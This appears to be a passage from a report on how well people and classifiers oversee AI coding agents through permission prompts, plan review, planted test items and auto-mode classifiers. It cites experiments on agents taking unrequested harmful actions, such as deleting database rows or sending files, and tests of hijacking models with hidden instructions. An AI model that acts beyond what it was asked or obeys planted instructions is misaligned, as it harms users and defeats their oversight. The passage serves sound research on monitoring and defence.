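| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The first two groups saw prompts for the same seven unrequested actions. The second group saw fewer harmless prompts but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about how someone would respond to the hundredth prompt of the day.

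The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate makes them look slightly worse than they were, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it. But the group also blocked the fewest unrequested actions overall, even counting automatic blocks. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an organisation can't use satisfaction to judge whether its prompts work.

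### Showing the consequence

Better results came from changing what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless without their history. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers, twenty per version of the prompt, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

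| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 s |

People rejected more safe requests as the prompts improved, so part of the gain came from a lower threshold for rejecting. But d′ also rose, which means they got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The last step, which only rearranged the facts, cut unsafe approvals from 39 to 29 of 120, and that difference could be chance.

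Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more alert than they would be at work. The better prompts also took twice as long to judge. Judging a hundred a day would take 55 minutes, so this repair is realistic only if the system shows far fewer prompts.

Reviewing a whole plan is one way to combine the two repairs, since the reviewer answers one question and sees several steps together. Users reject plans far more often than commands, but that doesn't show that they catch more of the bad ones. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. However, someone who approves a plan to "remove old files" has not seen which files the agent will choose. A program should therefore compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and ask again when they differ. An auditor needs to test the reviewer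 with faulty plans and the program with actions that depart from a sound plan.

Reading the record afterwards is not an easy substitute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read an agent's long step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues found that a clearer display helped people find errors faster but also made them wrongly confident.

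### Breaks and rotation

Breaks should help a tired reviewer. In the airport study that CASRA cites, the catch rate under heavy workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. This supports short shifts, although the early drop is small compared with the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's planted-command experiment.

A break won't help with habituation or a raised threshold. With rotation, the new reviewer may not know what the user asked the agent to do. An auditor could test rotation by handing half of the sessions to a fresh reviewer after 50 prompts and comparing the two halves' catch rates on commands planted after that point.

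### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means making a person think before she can accept a machine's answer, for example by requiring her to record her own verdict first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it prevents the machine's answer from anchoring hers and leaves a record for auditors. They add that users may like such systems less.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who saw an AI's diagnosis before giving their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. When the clinician went first, the AI's list included all three of her initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI worked independently. The sample had only 29 cases of each kind, but the gap is large. At least 96% of both groups said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence, but for clinicians who went first, that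 confidence may have rested on the AI repeating their own opinion. A system that asks the reviewer to judge first should therefore also hide her verdict from the AI.

The comparison of English breast screening centres also suggests that hiding the first verdict preserves disagreement, at least about decisions to recall. But more disagreement helps only if the reviewer is right often enough, and neither this comparison nor the overlap figures show that reviewers catch more errors when they judge before seeing the AI's answer. An auditor can test this by planting wrong AI answers and randomly choosing which reviewers see the answer before judging.

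A permission prompt is harder to repair this way because the agent's request is itself the recommendation. The closest equivalent is to have the reviewer write down what a command will change before she sees the agent's explanation, but this would be too slow for anything except rare, serious actions.

### Planting more bad items

Adding planted items mostly lowers the reviewer's threshold for rejecting, because people need less evidence to reject when bad items are common. When bad items were common, the reviewer in the earlier example caught 90% of them and wrongly rejected 10% of good items. When bad items were rare, she caught 65% and wrongly rejected 1.5%. Suppose extra planted items return her to the 90% and 10% rates, and 20 of her next 1,000 real items are bad.

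| | Bad items rare | Extra items planted |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items caught, of 20 | 13 | 18 |
| Good items rejected, of 980 | 15 | 98 |

She catches five more bad items but also raises 83 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 17 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is likely for a deleted database but unlikely for a typo. The effect will probably also fade once the planting stops.

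### Replacing the person with a classifier

The planted-command experiment is the best evidence for handing approvals to a classifier, since Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%. The classifier also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the sessions under the classifier. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, was harm that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale.

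The comparison was not randomised. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who used it may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they gave the agent. Session lengths may also have differed. If auto mode users let the agent run for longer, it had more chances to do harm, which would count against auto mode.

The flagging could distort the comparison even more. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions triggered flags. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 100 manual ones, about 6 of them harmful, and 300 auto mode ones, about 7 of them harmful. Auto mode would look safer because a smaller share of its flagged sessions were harmful, even though it had slightly more harmful flagged sessions in total. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, but it could settle the question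 by assigning willing users to one mode at random and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

Another of Anthropic's results is weak evidence about how much the classifier contributes. In tests by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran without permission checks or additional safeguards, and at that rate 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average.

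### Reasons to keep people involved

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, including sending a company's secrets elsewhere. To run one of these, a user has to leave auto mode or enter the command manually.

A person may also have information that the classifier lacks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the classifier could barely distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions until the researchers added rules the user had left unstated. The user would have known, for example, whether a colleague's files were off limits.

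Mitchell and colleagues add that developers can't test an agent in advance for every situation it will meet. They also recommend regular practice without AI, so that people keep the skills they need to step in. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. It warns that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can make it hard for people to verify the oversight.

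These are good reasons to keep a person in the decision, but her involvement alone doesn't make her approvals informative. The people who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands were involved too. The most promising arrangement may be to let a classifier handle routine actions and send a few serious ones to a person who has the time and information to judge them. The evidence for each part comes from different experiments, so an organisation that adopts it still has to plant serious items among those she reviews and measure how many she catches.

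### Retesting after a repair

A reviewer who has just failed a test will often start rejecting more, whether or not she has got better at spotting faults. The table shows two ways her catch rate could rise from 40% to 60% (the last row assumes 2% of real items are bad).

| | Before | Only the threshold moved | She tells items apart better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 11% | 4% |
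| Discrimination | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of real items rejected | 5% | 12% | 5% |

A manager who looked only at the rejection rate would prefer the middle column and think the repair in the last column had done nothing. Catch rate minus false-alarm rate rises in both cases, so the retest needs planted good items and d′ to distinguish the two. The organisation may still want a lower threshold, but it should know that this is the change it got. Breast screening programmes have the same difficulty, and *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* recommends looking together at how many women a radiologist recalls, how many cancers she finds and what share of her recalls are correct.

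The retest should use new items of similar difficulty, as many as any single test needs, and leave out the results that triggered the alarm. Those results probably included some bad luck, so the checker's score would tend to improve even without a repair. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues saw a similar pattern in English hospitals, where the relative risk of death fell by an estimated 38% immediately after an alert, although the alert letters went out about three months later. Leaving part of the team on the old system for a few weeks provides a comparison that allows for luck. A second retest a month or two later would show whether the improvement lasts after the novelty wears off.

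Once the reviewer passes, her chart can restart. Hubig and colleagues point out that resetting the score to zero is appropriate only if someone has investigated and corrected the problem. If it is unclear whether that has happened, the score can restart partway to the alarm threshold. If it restarts at 2, for example, two misses in a row would raise the alarm again.
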